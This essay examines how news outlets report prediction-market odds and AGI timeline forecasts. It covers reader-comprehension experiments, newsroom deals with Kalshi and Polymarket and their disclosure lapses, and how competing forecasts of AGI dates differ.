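> In late July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds that by early September 2027 someone would announce an AI able to pass four tests, including a mathematics exam and a video game. They gave a one in four chance that this would not happen until after October 2029. About 1,800 people had made forecasts.

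"Gave even odds" replaces "predicts", and the named tests replace "human-like". The month is included because the median had been June 2028 only weeks before. The one-in-four chance of a long wait replaces the interquartile range, which most readers will find harder to follow.

Miller's opening sentence gives a federal AI safety bill "a mere 13%" likelihood of becoming law "by 2027". The contract covers laws enacted before the end of 2026, but a reader could easily take "by 2027" to include 2027 itself. That would give Congress 19 months instead of seven. Miller does give the deadline further down, along with the volume, so most of what the opening needs is already in the article. It could read:

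> On 30 May, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 13% chance that a federal law containing any of several listed AI rules would be enacted by the end of 2026, down from 23% in mid-May. Trading on the question had totaled about $99,000 since November.

"Any of several listed rules" is clumsy, but it describes the contract more accurately than "AI safety bill". The word "mere" is gone because it implies that 13% is low. Most bills in Congress never become law, so 13% could as easily be surprisingly high. Nechepurenko argues that commentators use market numbers as shorthand for momentum, decline or inevitability, and in practice they do this with adjectives like "mere".

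### How readers take a percentage

Most research on how readers understand published probabilities concerns elections, where a chance of winning is easy to confuse with a share of the vote. Tufts Now's *Could prediction markets replace election polling* (2026) gives a typical example from the Senate race in Maine. A poll had the Democrat ahead by 49% to 46%, while Polymarket put the chance of a Democratic win at 68%. These figures are compatible, since a candidate with a three-point lead wins roughly two times in three if the final lead is likely to differ from the poll by about six points in either direction.

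Journalists can also blur the difference between a probability and a margin of victory. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) describes Polymarket as predicting in 2024 that Donald Trump would win "by 58 to 42 percent". Those were chances of winning, but "by" makes them sound like a margin. The next sentence gives the Electoral College result, 312 votes to 226, which happens to be 58% to 42%. A reader could think the market had forecast the result to the nearest percentage point.

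*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested this confusion on 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Each person read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. The researchers randomly showed them that candidate's projected vote share, chance of winning, or both. The vote shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the matching chances of winning from 13% to 87%. Everyone then estimated the vote share and the chance of winning, and rated how sure they were of the result.

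The table gives the average answers when the candidate was furthest ahead.

| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, although the projection behind it was a ten-point win. Across all the numbers shown, people who saw a chance of winning were about seven points more certain of the result, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who saw a vote share. Some people confused the two quantities. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one point of that number.

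The two formats were less equivalent than Westwood and colleagues suggest. They calculated the 87% from the variation between individual simulated surveys, but they based the displayed margin of error, two points either way, on the much smaller uncertainty in the average of 20 surveys. Anyone who trusted "55%, plus or minus two" should have been almost certain the candidate would win, so people who saw vote shares were even further off than the table shows.

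Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment showed people to be underconfident when they see a probability. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and wrote that he couldn't find support for Silver's claim in the paper. The last column of the table does support the claim, because people who had just read "87%" put the chance at about 70% on average. Westwood and colleagues were still right about the margin, since the same readers can shrink a probability towards 50% and still expect a landslide.

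Separate experiments by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen support the finding about margins. Gelman describes six studies with 2,995 people, plus 12 smaller replications and extensions. In one study, 1,163 people saw a real forecast for the 2016 presidential election. Those who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, while the forecast was 52.6%. The pattern also appeared in forecasts about sports, film ratings and balls drawn from an urn. Urminsky adds that people who see a margin underestimate the favourite's chances, so replacing probabilities with margins would introduce a different error.

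### Does any of this apply to AI?

This confusion arises only when readers could mistake the percentage for another quantity. A bill either becomes law or doesn't, so a reader who sees 13% has no margin of victory to exaggerate. But the reader may take 13% as the share of traders who expect the law to pass, much as one newsletter took a quarter of the probability for AGI as a quarter of the forecasters. In a contest between companies, readers could take 70% for Google and 23% for Anthropic as test scores or market shares, and conclude that Google's model was three times as good. The traders might think the two models are almost equal and still be fairly sure which will come out slightly ahead.

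The shrinking towards 50% could carry over more directly to AI forecasts, because it concerns the probability itself. If readers treat a 13% chance of an AI law as they treated an 87% chance of a win, they will remember it as something like 30%. Rakich believes that people do the opposite and round 70% up to 100%. The experiment doesn't support this for the average reader, though a minority could still round up.

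None of these experiments used a date, and a median date for AGI doesn't include a percentage. We therefore have no good reason to assume that findings about "87%" apply to how people read "November 2030".

Westwood and colleagues also used a game to test whether forecasts change what people do. Over five rounds, 1,171 people decided whether to pay $1 to "vote" for their team, which would raise its chance of winning. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before each decision, they saw an invented forecast. When the forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even, the share who voted fell by 3.4 points, and at 40 points from even it fell by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

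A donor or campaigner deciding whether to support an AI bill faces a similar choice, because the effort seems less worthwhile once the outcome looks settled. A bill at 13% is 37 points from even, so the game's results would suggest a drop of about six points in the share who give their support. That is a guess from a game with $1 stakes, and the evidence from real elections is weaker. In the first experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Urminsky and Shen combined four studies with 854 people and found no significant effect on voting intentions. Gelman thought their samples were too small to settle the question and said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

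No published experiment seems to have tested how readers interpret market odds in a news story. The nearest recent work is *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty* (2026), which analysed Reddit posts and comments about charts of market prices. Users often asked whether they should trust the chart. They wanted to know whether enough money had been traded, where the data came from and whether they had understood the rules. These questions resemble the items on Ibrahim and Zaki's list, which suggests that some readers would use those details if reporters printed them. But people who discuss betting charts on Reddit are not typical newspaper readers. In the Scripps poll, 44% of voters trusted prediction markets to forecast accurately, compared with 67% of Generation Z.

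Ibrahim and Zaki leave open whether the extra details would change what readers believe, and the one relevant result is discouraging. Half of the people who saw a vote share in the first experiment also saw its margin of error, which didn't change their answers. A range from 2028 to 2036 may be harder to ignore than a margin of two points, but nobody has tested that.

The stronger argument for attribution is that anyone who later reuses the number can look up the contract and see, for example, that the price has since halved. This is useful even if the average reader doesn't notice the trading volume.

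### Fitting it into a sentence

An editor may reasonably object that the AGI version above is 56 words long, when the headline was only seven. The version about the bill is 47 words, a little more than twice the length of Miller's opening sentence.

The details of where a forecast came from take up little space in a news story. News From The States' *Election betting is booming as the midterms near* (2026) opens with two sentences, 32 words in all, about the Senate race in Minnesota. They give the time (Friday morning), the platform (Kalshi), the event, the 87% chance of a Democratic win and the trading volume (over $1.8 million). The passage can be this short because readers already know what winning a Senate race means. Forecasts about AI take longer to report because the event needs explaining, and leaving out that explanation does more damage than any other cut.

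When space is tight, a reporter can move the trading volume to a second sentence or a caption, and needs to mention unusual trading only if there was any. If the forecast is of a date, the story should still include the spread. A link to the question page is useful online, but the story still needs the date of the forecast, because the number on the page will have changed by the time many readers click.

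A headline has no room for any of this, but it can leave out the number. "Bettors doubt Congress will pass an AI law this year" is shorter than most headlines with a percentage, and it would have been fair at 27%, 23% or 13%. A reporter can also leave the odds out of the story altogether. G. Elliott Morris, who used to run FiveThirtyEight, told Columbia Journalism Review that "absolutely no one has to be reporting this information". That is good advice for a reporter who has room for the percentage but not for an explanation of what it measures, though it goes too far for a story about what traders expect.

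## Judging a newsroom's deal with a prediction market

Several large news organizations have signed contracts to show prediction market odds. The market supplies live prices, and sometimes money, and the newsroom shows the prices on air or on its site. Knowing what the existing deals involve would help editors who are considering one and readers who wonder why odds appear on a news site.

### What the partners show

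Some deals only display prices, while others also steer people towards a bet. *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more* (Dunnette, 2025) announced a feature that only displays prices. Users type in a question, such as what GDP growth will be this year, and see the current probabilities and how they have changed. Yahoo also encouraged betting. It planned a Yahoo Finance page of Polymarket odds next to related news, and promised that it would help people make "smarter, more strategic prediction market investments" (Yahoo, 2025). It also planned to show Polymarket trades on some Yahoo Sports pages, where fans could reach them with one click.

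On television, the usual format is a ticker. The Block's *Kalshi becomes CNN's official partner, integrating prediction market data into programming* (2025) describes one that runs during CNN segments featuring Kalshi's prices. The network's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, leads the coverage, which includes politics, news, culture and weather, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). Two days after the CNN deal, Kalshi (2025) announced a similar ticker for CNBC programmes such as *Squawk Box* and a page on its own site with markets that CNBC selects.

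Fox Corporation's *FOX to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across FOX News Media and FOX One* (2026) describes a deal that covers Fox News, Fox Business, Fox Weather and a streaming service. Kalshi works directly with Fox's production teams on graphics. According to TheWrap's *Fox Corp, Kalshi Strike Deal to Bring Prediction Data to TV, Streaming*, Fox News will not use the data in its election coverage because it has its own election data team.

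Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, puts Polymarket odds on home pages, market pages and some printed pages. Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) also announced a calendar of the earnings traders expect companies to report. These prices come from Polymarket's international platform, which the US derivatives regulator does not oversee. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Deal With Dow Jones Brings Data to WSJ, MarketWatch, Barron’s* (2026) notes that Polymarket's regulated US exchange offered only sports markets at the time.

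The newsletter site Substack lets writers embed live Polymarket odds in posts and short notes. One in five of Substack's 250 highest-earning publications had used an earlier version of the tool.

| Outlet | Partner | Announced | Exclusive | What is known about payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Finance | Kalshi and Polymarket | 6 November 2025 | No | Not stated |
| Yahoo Finance | Polymarket | Mid-November 2025 | Yes | Not stated |
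| CNN | Kalshi | 2 December 2025 | Yes | CNN pays no licence fee; Kalshi reportedly pays CNN |
| CNBC | Kalshi | 4 December 2025 | Yes | Kalshi reportedly pays CNBC, which also earns from new customers and owns a minority stake |
| Dow Jones | Polymarket | 7 January 2026 | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Substack | Polymarket | February 2026 | Not stated | Polymarket sponsors some writers who use the tools |
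| Fox | Kalshi | 7 April 2026 | Not stated | Paid product placement; amount not disclosed |

CBS has since joined the list. Zhang (2026) reported on that deal in October in *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage*. Time and Sports Illustrated have agreements with Galactic, a smaller platform. The Associated Press instead licenses its own election data to Kalshi.

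An exclusive deal seems to restrict the newsroom more than the platform. Kalshi's exclusive deal with CNBC came two days after its one with CNN, and Kalshi later signed Fox and CBS.

### Who pays, and for what

None of the partners has published the full terms of its deal. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told Axios that CNN would not pay to license the data. But TheWrap's *Inside Media’s Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets*, from January 2026, cites an unnamed source who said that Kalshi pays both CNN and CNBC. Kalshi declined to comment, and CNN would not discuss the terms. Legum's *How Kalshi infects the news* also cites reporting by The New Yorker that Kalshi pays CNN.

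CNBC has confirmed more. Its spokesperson described a multi-year relationship that covers advertising and customer acquisition, and the disclosure notice on some of its articles also lists a minority investment in Kalshi. Legum, who runs the newsletter Popular Information, explains that CNBC earns a fee whenever it turns a viewer into a Kalshi user.

These ties create different incentives. Payment for showing odds gives CNBC a reason to show them even when they add little to a story. A fee for each new customer gives it a reason to feature markets that make viewers want to bet, which may not be the ones with the most reliable prices. Owning part of Kalshi means CNBC could lose money by reporting damaging news about the company.

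In an early 2026 interview for News Over Noise's *Place Your Bets*, Legum worried that a network with a share of betting revenue might cover events in ways that encouraged betting. Legum called this speculative because the terms were unknown. A fee for new customers creates much the same temptation. None of this proves that a payment changed any particular story.

Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* asks why Kalshi needs to pay for coverage if its odds are newsworthy. The prices are public, so the networks could quote them for free. The article concludes that paying makes sense only if it secures more coverage than the networks would otherwise give. That is hard to dispute, since a newsroom that wanted a live feed and ready-made graphics would presumably pay Kalshi for them.

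Kalshi may simply be buying publicity, like any advertiser. News organizations have long kept their advertising and editorial departments apart, and The New Republic reports that the same separation should in theory apply here. That separation is harder to maintain when the advertiser's product is a number that the presenter reads out as news.

### Where CNBC left out its disclosure

The claim that in "at least 22" cases CNBC failed to disclose its interest comes from Legum's article, a joint investigation by Popular Information and the newsletter Public Notice published on 6 July 2026. The count seems to cover only written pieces, because the article discusses television separately. It dates 11 of the cases, all between 10 June and 2 July. The follow-up article refers to more than 20 occasions "on air or on its website", so a writer who relied on it could easily misdescribe the original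 count.

Legum also counted 58 CNBC articles since December that did little more than advertise a Kalshi market. Legum's article doesn't establish that the 22 cases where CNBC omitted the notice are all among these 58, so the omission rate is unknown and can't be calculated as 22 out of 58 (38%).

Legum's clearest example from television is a *Squawk Box* interview on 26 June with Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California. The host said that Kalshi gave Hilton a 9.5% chance of winning, and the screen showed the odds with a Kalshi QR code. Nobody mentioned that CNBC had a financial interest in Kalshi.

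CNBC replied that it discloses commercial relationships when they are "directly relevant to the story", as it does when covering exchanges and data providers. Popular Information answered by citing pairs of similar articles. In one pair, CNBC included the notice in a 29 May piece on whether Elon Musk would become the first trillionaire after SpaceX's stock market debut, but not in a 15 June piece on whether SpaceX would reach Mars. Both were about what traders expected of SpaceX. CNBC did not respond when asked who decides what is relevant.

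CNN's disclosure is more regular but less informative. Legum counted at least 115 segments of "The Odds", which end with a line saying that Kalshi "brought" the segment to viewers. The line sounds like ordinary sponsorship, and Kalshi leaves it out of the clips it posts on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *Odds and Ends* (2026) describes a segment in which Enten credited Kalshi for the midterm election odds but did not disclose the partnership. CNN did include a disclaimer in an article about the Trump family's ties to prediction markets.

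Kalshi told Popular Information that "people aren't dumb" and can decide for themselves what to make of the odds once they hear the disclosures. That is a fair defence only of the segments and articles that included a disclosure.

### Do the odds improve the news?

Newsrooms mostly defend market odds as one more source. CNBC's editor-in-chief, David Cho, told TheWrap that the odds were "not the definitive word" but were useful for questions with little other data. Few polls would ask who will be the next chair of the Federal Reserve, for example. Prices also respond to news within minutes, while a good poll takes days. Nolly Evans, a Dow Jones executive, said its reporters had been quoting Polymarket before the deal and could now chart its data more easily. CNN has called the odds a complement to polling and said the partnership doesn't affect its editorial judgment.

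Dustin Gouker has warned about unlabelled sponsorship, but he thinks journalists should use the odds. In *Are Prediction Markets Actually Good for Journalism?*, a March 2026 interview in Columbia Journalism Review, he said markets were the best guide to who would control the House of Representatives, because polling is very hard before the parties have chosen their candidates. He also said markets couldn't replace polls, since traders rely on polls themselves.

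Gouker also described two recent failures in heavily traded markets. Traders had expected Ken Paxton to win the first round of the Texas Senate primary easily, but John Cornyn came first. Kalshi traders had forecast 60,000 new US jobs in February, but the country lost 90,000. Two failures picked out afterwards can't show how often such markets are wrong, since an 80% favourite should lose one time in five. But they do show why presenters shouldn't treat the favourite as the winner.

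Critics object that traders don't represent the public. The New Republic cites a March NBC News poll in which only 3% of Americans were investing in prediction markets. This is a serious problem if a newsroom presents odds as public opinion, but much less of one if it presents them as a forecast. The New Republic also describes research from London Business School and Yale that attributes the markets' accuracy to informed traders with fewer than 4% of accounts. If that is right, a more representative crowd might well produce worse forecasts, and Cho's phrase for the odds, "wisdom from the crowds", misdescribes the source of their accuracy.

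CNN's coverage of Greenland better illustrates the risk of quoting a thin market. On 7 January 2026, Enten and a co-host, John Berman, discussed a 43% chance on Kalshi that President Trump would acquire part of the island. Berman said the figure meant that "a lot of people made bets", and Enten called it a "very high chance". Legum examined Kalshi's data and found that the price had risen from 30% to 39% between 3 and 5 January on just $24,000 of YES trades. It had briefly reached 60% on 4 January.

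The rise may still have been reasonable. US forces had captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, so traders had reason to take Trump's other threats more seriously. Berman's explanation was wrong in any case, because a price of 43% doesn't show how many people have bet, and Kalshi doesn't disclose the number. The contract runs until January 2029, so nobody can yet say whether the odds were too high. By April, CNN's ticker showed 36%.

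Legum also cites an unpublished study of 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, which found that prices in Kalshi's political markets were too close to 50%. If so, viewers should read a Kalshi price of 8% for a political event as a probability below 8%, and a price of 90% as a probability above 90%. This is awkward for a network that has promoted these markets as more accurate than other sources.

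Some of the audience may also lose money. A QR code beside a candidate's odds makes it very easy for viewers to bet on the news they are watching. Cable news viewers are disproportionately old, and Lia Nower, who directs a centre for gambling studies at Rutgers University, told Columbia Journalism Review that the gambling industry now wants to bring middle-aged and older adults online. CNN gave the magazine no indication that it was tracking how the odds affected older viewers.

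### Legitimacy during a legal fight

Prediction markets can gain more than advertising from these deals. US states and the companies that run the markets are fighting over whether the contracts are financial derivatives, which a federal agency regulates, or gambling, which the states regulate. The dispute had produced more than twenty federal lawsuits by April 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026).

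Most of the trading looks like gambling. Legum quotes Pew Research Center figures showing that sports made up 80% of Kalshi's volume and politics 4%. News partnerships give the small non-sports share far more prominence. Jonathan Cohen, who works on gambling policy at the American Institute for Boys and Men, told The New Republic that prediction-market companies could point to CNN, CNBC and Fox as proof of their value to society.

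Kalshi and Fox already use a version of this argument. Their joint announcement says that newsrooms have adopted Kalshi's data. When Columbia Journalism Review asked Fox about its deal, Fox referred the magazine to a press release that makes the same point. Each new partner can then cite the earlier ones, although those partners may have adopted the data partly because of Kalshi's payments.

Bookmakers have sponsored sports coverage for years, but they never claimed to improve on the reporting. Nik Usher, a communication scholar quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, sees this as the main difference between them and prediction markets. On the day of the CNN deal, Kalshi called its data a "powerful complement" to the network's journalism. The same day, according to Popular Information's *The casino-fication of news*, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said the company was "replacing debate,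 subjectivity, and talk with markets, accuracy, and truth". Polymarket's chief executive has called his company "News 2.0". An editor who signs such a deal may be helping to build a competitor.

The partners must also cover the fight as news. *Kalshi Is Cozy With Trump* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that Congress was expected to investigate betting markets and that both Kalshi and Polymarket had been hiring Democrats. Two days later, Kalshi ended its advisory contract with Donald Trump Jr. after his investment firm increased its stake in Polymarket, according to *Kalshi ends Trump Jr advisory contract after 1789 Capital raises Polymarket stake* (Prediction News, 2026). Kalshi said the decision was mutual and not political. Older articles that describe him as an adviser to both companies are out of date. CNBC partly owns one of the companies it covers in such stories.

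### AI markets are rare in the known examples

Substack's announcement mentions one AI market. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar embedded Polymarket odds in a note about how Anthropic's research had changed traders' views of AI models' performance. Substack doesn't give the market's trading volume. The embed updates automatically, so the odds shown beside Azhar's comment may no longer match what he wrote.

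AI markets are hard to find in the television examples. Columbia Journalism Review noted three items on CNN's ticker in April, which were about Greenland, petrol prices and whether Ariana Grande would have a number one hit. None of the CNBC headlines that Legum and Popular Information list is about AI. These are a few examples from months of coverage, so the networks may well have shown AI odds at other times.

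Crowd forecasts about AI seem more likely to appear on finance pages than elsewhere in the news. Polymarket's market on Anthropic's stock market valuation would suit Dow Jones, but showing its odds in a small box on a home page would make them look as reliable as a share price, even though far less money is staked on them.

### What to settle before signing

An editor should first decide what the newsroom will accept from the platform besides data. Refusing equity and fees for new customers would remove the two conflicts of interest that are hardest to explain to readers. If the newsroom accepts either, a notice should appear wherever the odds do, including on tickers and in clips that the platform reposts. CNBC judges relevance story by story, and as a result one SpaceX article carried a notice while another didn't. The notice should also use plainer words than "customer acquisition". For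 example, "CNBC owns part of Kalshi and earns money when viewers open accounts" would take a few seconds to read aloud.

The newsroom also needs a minimum level of trading for any market it displays, which none of the announcements mentions. Total volume is the easiest measure but a poor one. By mid-2026, a $100,000 minimum would have excluded Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI but allowed the far more erratic contract on an AI agent suing a human.

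A better test is the cost of moving the price five points, which software can calculate from a live feed of the order book. A minimum of $20,000 would rule out nearly half of the Polymarket contracts for which Ibrahim and Zaki estimated this cost, and more than half of those about technology. Editors who find that too strict could still show a market below it, with its volume beside the price. A partner newsroom is also well placed to ask for figures that the platform doesn't publish, such as Kalshi's number of traders.

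The agreement should say that the newsroom may quote rival platforms, because "exclusive" is ambiguous. Axios took the word to mean that CNN would not work with any other supplier of prediction market data, while Legum writes that CNN cannot report Polymarket's odds at all. This matters for AI coverage because the platforms' contracts cover different events, as those on AGI do. An editor who may quote only one platform might have to use a contract that doesn't fit the story. A partner can carry both platforms' odds, as Google Finance does.

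Finally, journalists should choose the markets, regardless of which ones bring in customers. CNBC selects those on its Kalshi page, but the Fox announcement promises only "relevant" data and doesn't specify who decides what is relevant. The newsroom should be able to remove a market at any time and rewrite its title. For example, a ticker that copied the title of Polymarket's "AI safety bill" contract would mislead viewers about what the contract covers, even if the network had fully disclosed the deal.

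## Comparing the forecasts that opposing sides quote

A writer arguing about AGI has many more forecasts to choose from than a newsroom with a contract for one market's odds. In 2026 the available dates included 2027, 2030, 2050 and 2116, so two writers could quote real sources accurately and still differ by almost ninety years. The difference comes from how the sources define AGI, what their forecasters believe, and which source each writer chooses.

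### The dates on offer

The main late date comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) confirms the experts' median of 2050, but that date depends on a condition that is easy to omit. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, so the 2050 date leaves out a 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. Questions about what panelists will say have caused problems before, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes.

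Including that one-in-five chance makes the experts' date later. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough, since the two medians may come from different people. The Metaculus median of November 2030 already allows for very late dates, so it should be compared with 2057, which makes the gap about 27 years instead of 20.

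The early dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The range presumably reflects disagreement among them. They also expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They call for such a slowdown, so a later arrival might only mean that people followed their advice. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians as of January 2026.

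The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, lists nine forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Eight describe an event that someone could at least try to check, such as a US state requiring businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents. The ninth is just "AGI 2027," with no definition or probability.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to happen | Median | Source |
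|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | One system can pass four tests, including assembling a model car | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that an AI on sale beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, for at most five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
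| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | December 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| Eli Lifland | January 2026 | Same | January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures Project team | November 2026 | Same | Around the end of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
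| State of AI Report | 2026 | Not defined | "2027", with no probability | State of AI Report |

Reviews that collect such dates can be partly out of date. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. But its summary table still shows the January 2025 figure of a 25% chance by 2027, so someone who copied only the table would give a date two years earlier than the February 2026 forecast.

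### How much of the gap is definition?

In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts measured the effect of a definition by putting two definitions to similar participants. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second, so the choice of question alone moved the median by 69 years.

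The two events are unlikely to be 69 years apart, because an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out. Its review suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping certain jobs, such as priest, even after AI could do them better. Or they may not have thought carefully about the question. In that case, neither date is a settled belief, and anyone who quotes one should mention the other.

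We can measure differences in belief by comparing different people's answers to the same question. On LEAP, experts' and superforecasters' forecasts now differ by only three years. The two groups were much further apart in a 2022 tournament, which asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050, and the experts, about a dozen people, gave 45.5%.

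The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project must come mostly from different beliefs about how soon AI will improve, because the AI Futures Project gives earlier dates for a more demanding level of ability. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to beat the top human experts 15 to 19 years before the LEAP experts expected it to beat the 90th percentile. LEAP's definition also requires the AI to be on sale, affordable and recognised by most of the panel, which could add a few years but probably not 15.

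The two groups may disagree about less than their dates suggest. The November update relies heavily on a report by METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that this is evidence only about automating AI research. People who forecast late dates usually think that the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that excels at everything, will be slow because it needs data from other fields. METR's report doesn't address that step. So someone could consistently expect automated AI researchers in 2027 and AGI in 2045, and writers on opposite sides could both quote that person's forecasts.

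It is harder to tell how much of the gap between LEAP and Metaculus comes from the questions and how much from the forecasters. Each question has a requirement that the other lacks, a robot for Metaculus and competence across every office job for LEAP. Without a group that has answered both questions, any split would be a guess.

### The exchange over 2081 and 2116

In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A commenter on a version titled *The case for AGI by 2030* objected that it opened with the opinions of the heads of AI companies, who have strong reasons to name early dates. The commenter wrote that experts and superforecasters give far later dates in surveys. The median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116, and the median superforecaster in another gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081.

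The 2116 date is a real result, and the critic correctly described it as the forecast for automating all jobs. But the same survey's forecast for AI that can do every task, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, was 2047. By leaving that date out, the critic made the researchers look far more sceptical than they were.

The 2081 date appears to come from the tournament question about Bostrom, where superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The critic didn't mention that the forecasts were from 2022, or that experts in the same tournament gave nearly even odds by 2050.

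In reply, Todd agreed that the superforecasters' estimate was worth considering, but called it weak evidence because it predated ChatGPT. He added that they had made very wrong forecasts about computing power, didn't seem to know much about AI, and had earned their reputation on near-term political events.

He was right about the date. In 2026, superforecasters on LEAP gave 2047, and even after allowing for the condition attached to that number, their answer is probably more than twenty years earlier than 2081. The definitions differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to forecasters changing their minds. But the critic could have cited 2047 instead and kept the argument, because it is still well after 2030.

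The complaint about expertise has held up less well. LEAP's superforecasters now give an earlier date for AGI than its AI experts do, and they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts do. Evidently, knowing less about AI doesn't always lead people to predict late dates. Skill on near-term questions may also fail to carry over to AGI for Metaculus users and for Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who in 2023 gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. Todd's review for 80,000 Hours is fairer than his comment because it lists this weakness for all three groups.

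Todd also cited the survey the critic had used, for a 25% chance by 2032 of AI that can do all tasks better than a human, although his own review is sceptical of that survey's specific numbers. The critic had quoted the same researchers for 2116, and neither of them mentioned 2047. A further comment accused Todd of playing up expert opinion when it supported his thesis and playing it down when it didn't, which reasonably describes both sides.

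### One more case from each side

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens with the statement that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted AGI within five years, and the opening includes no forecast from anyone who expects it later. Kokotajlo and his colleagues write that the scenario isn't an exhortation, although several of them now urge a pause in AI development.

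It also treats the three predictions as if they were about the same thing. 80,000 Hours marks the definition used by company leaders as "unclear". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* covers only one of these companies, and has to work out what Anthropic means by "powerful AI" before explaining why the forecast is unlikely to come true.

People who doubt that AGI is close have made similar use of Kokotajlo's own dates. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian and several other outlets compared the group's old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Counting from 2027, the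 old most likely year, adds another year. The group accepts that the mistake was easy to make, because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

*AI in 2026* (2025), from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, described a "progressive walk-back" of predictions of AGI in 2027 and cited it as one reason to expect 2026 to be a "Year of Delays". Its evidence included interviews on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

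The forecast dates then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again, and the much larger change followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Anyone who cited these people in 2025 as evidence of delay has the same reason to cite them now, but nobody seems to have counted how many have.

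### Does the better record settle it?

Writers can defend their choice of source by pointing to its record. Todd's October 2026 scoring is the most useful evidence here, and it favours those who expected fast progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving one of the most famous unsolved mathematical problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also scored five of his own formal forecasts. Three fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too slow.

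In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

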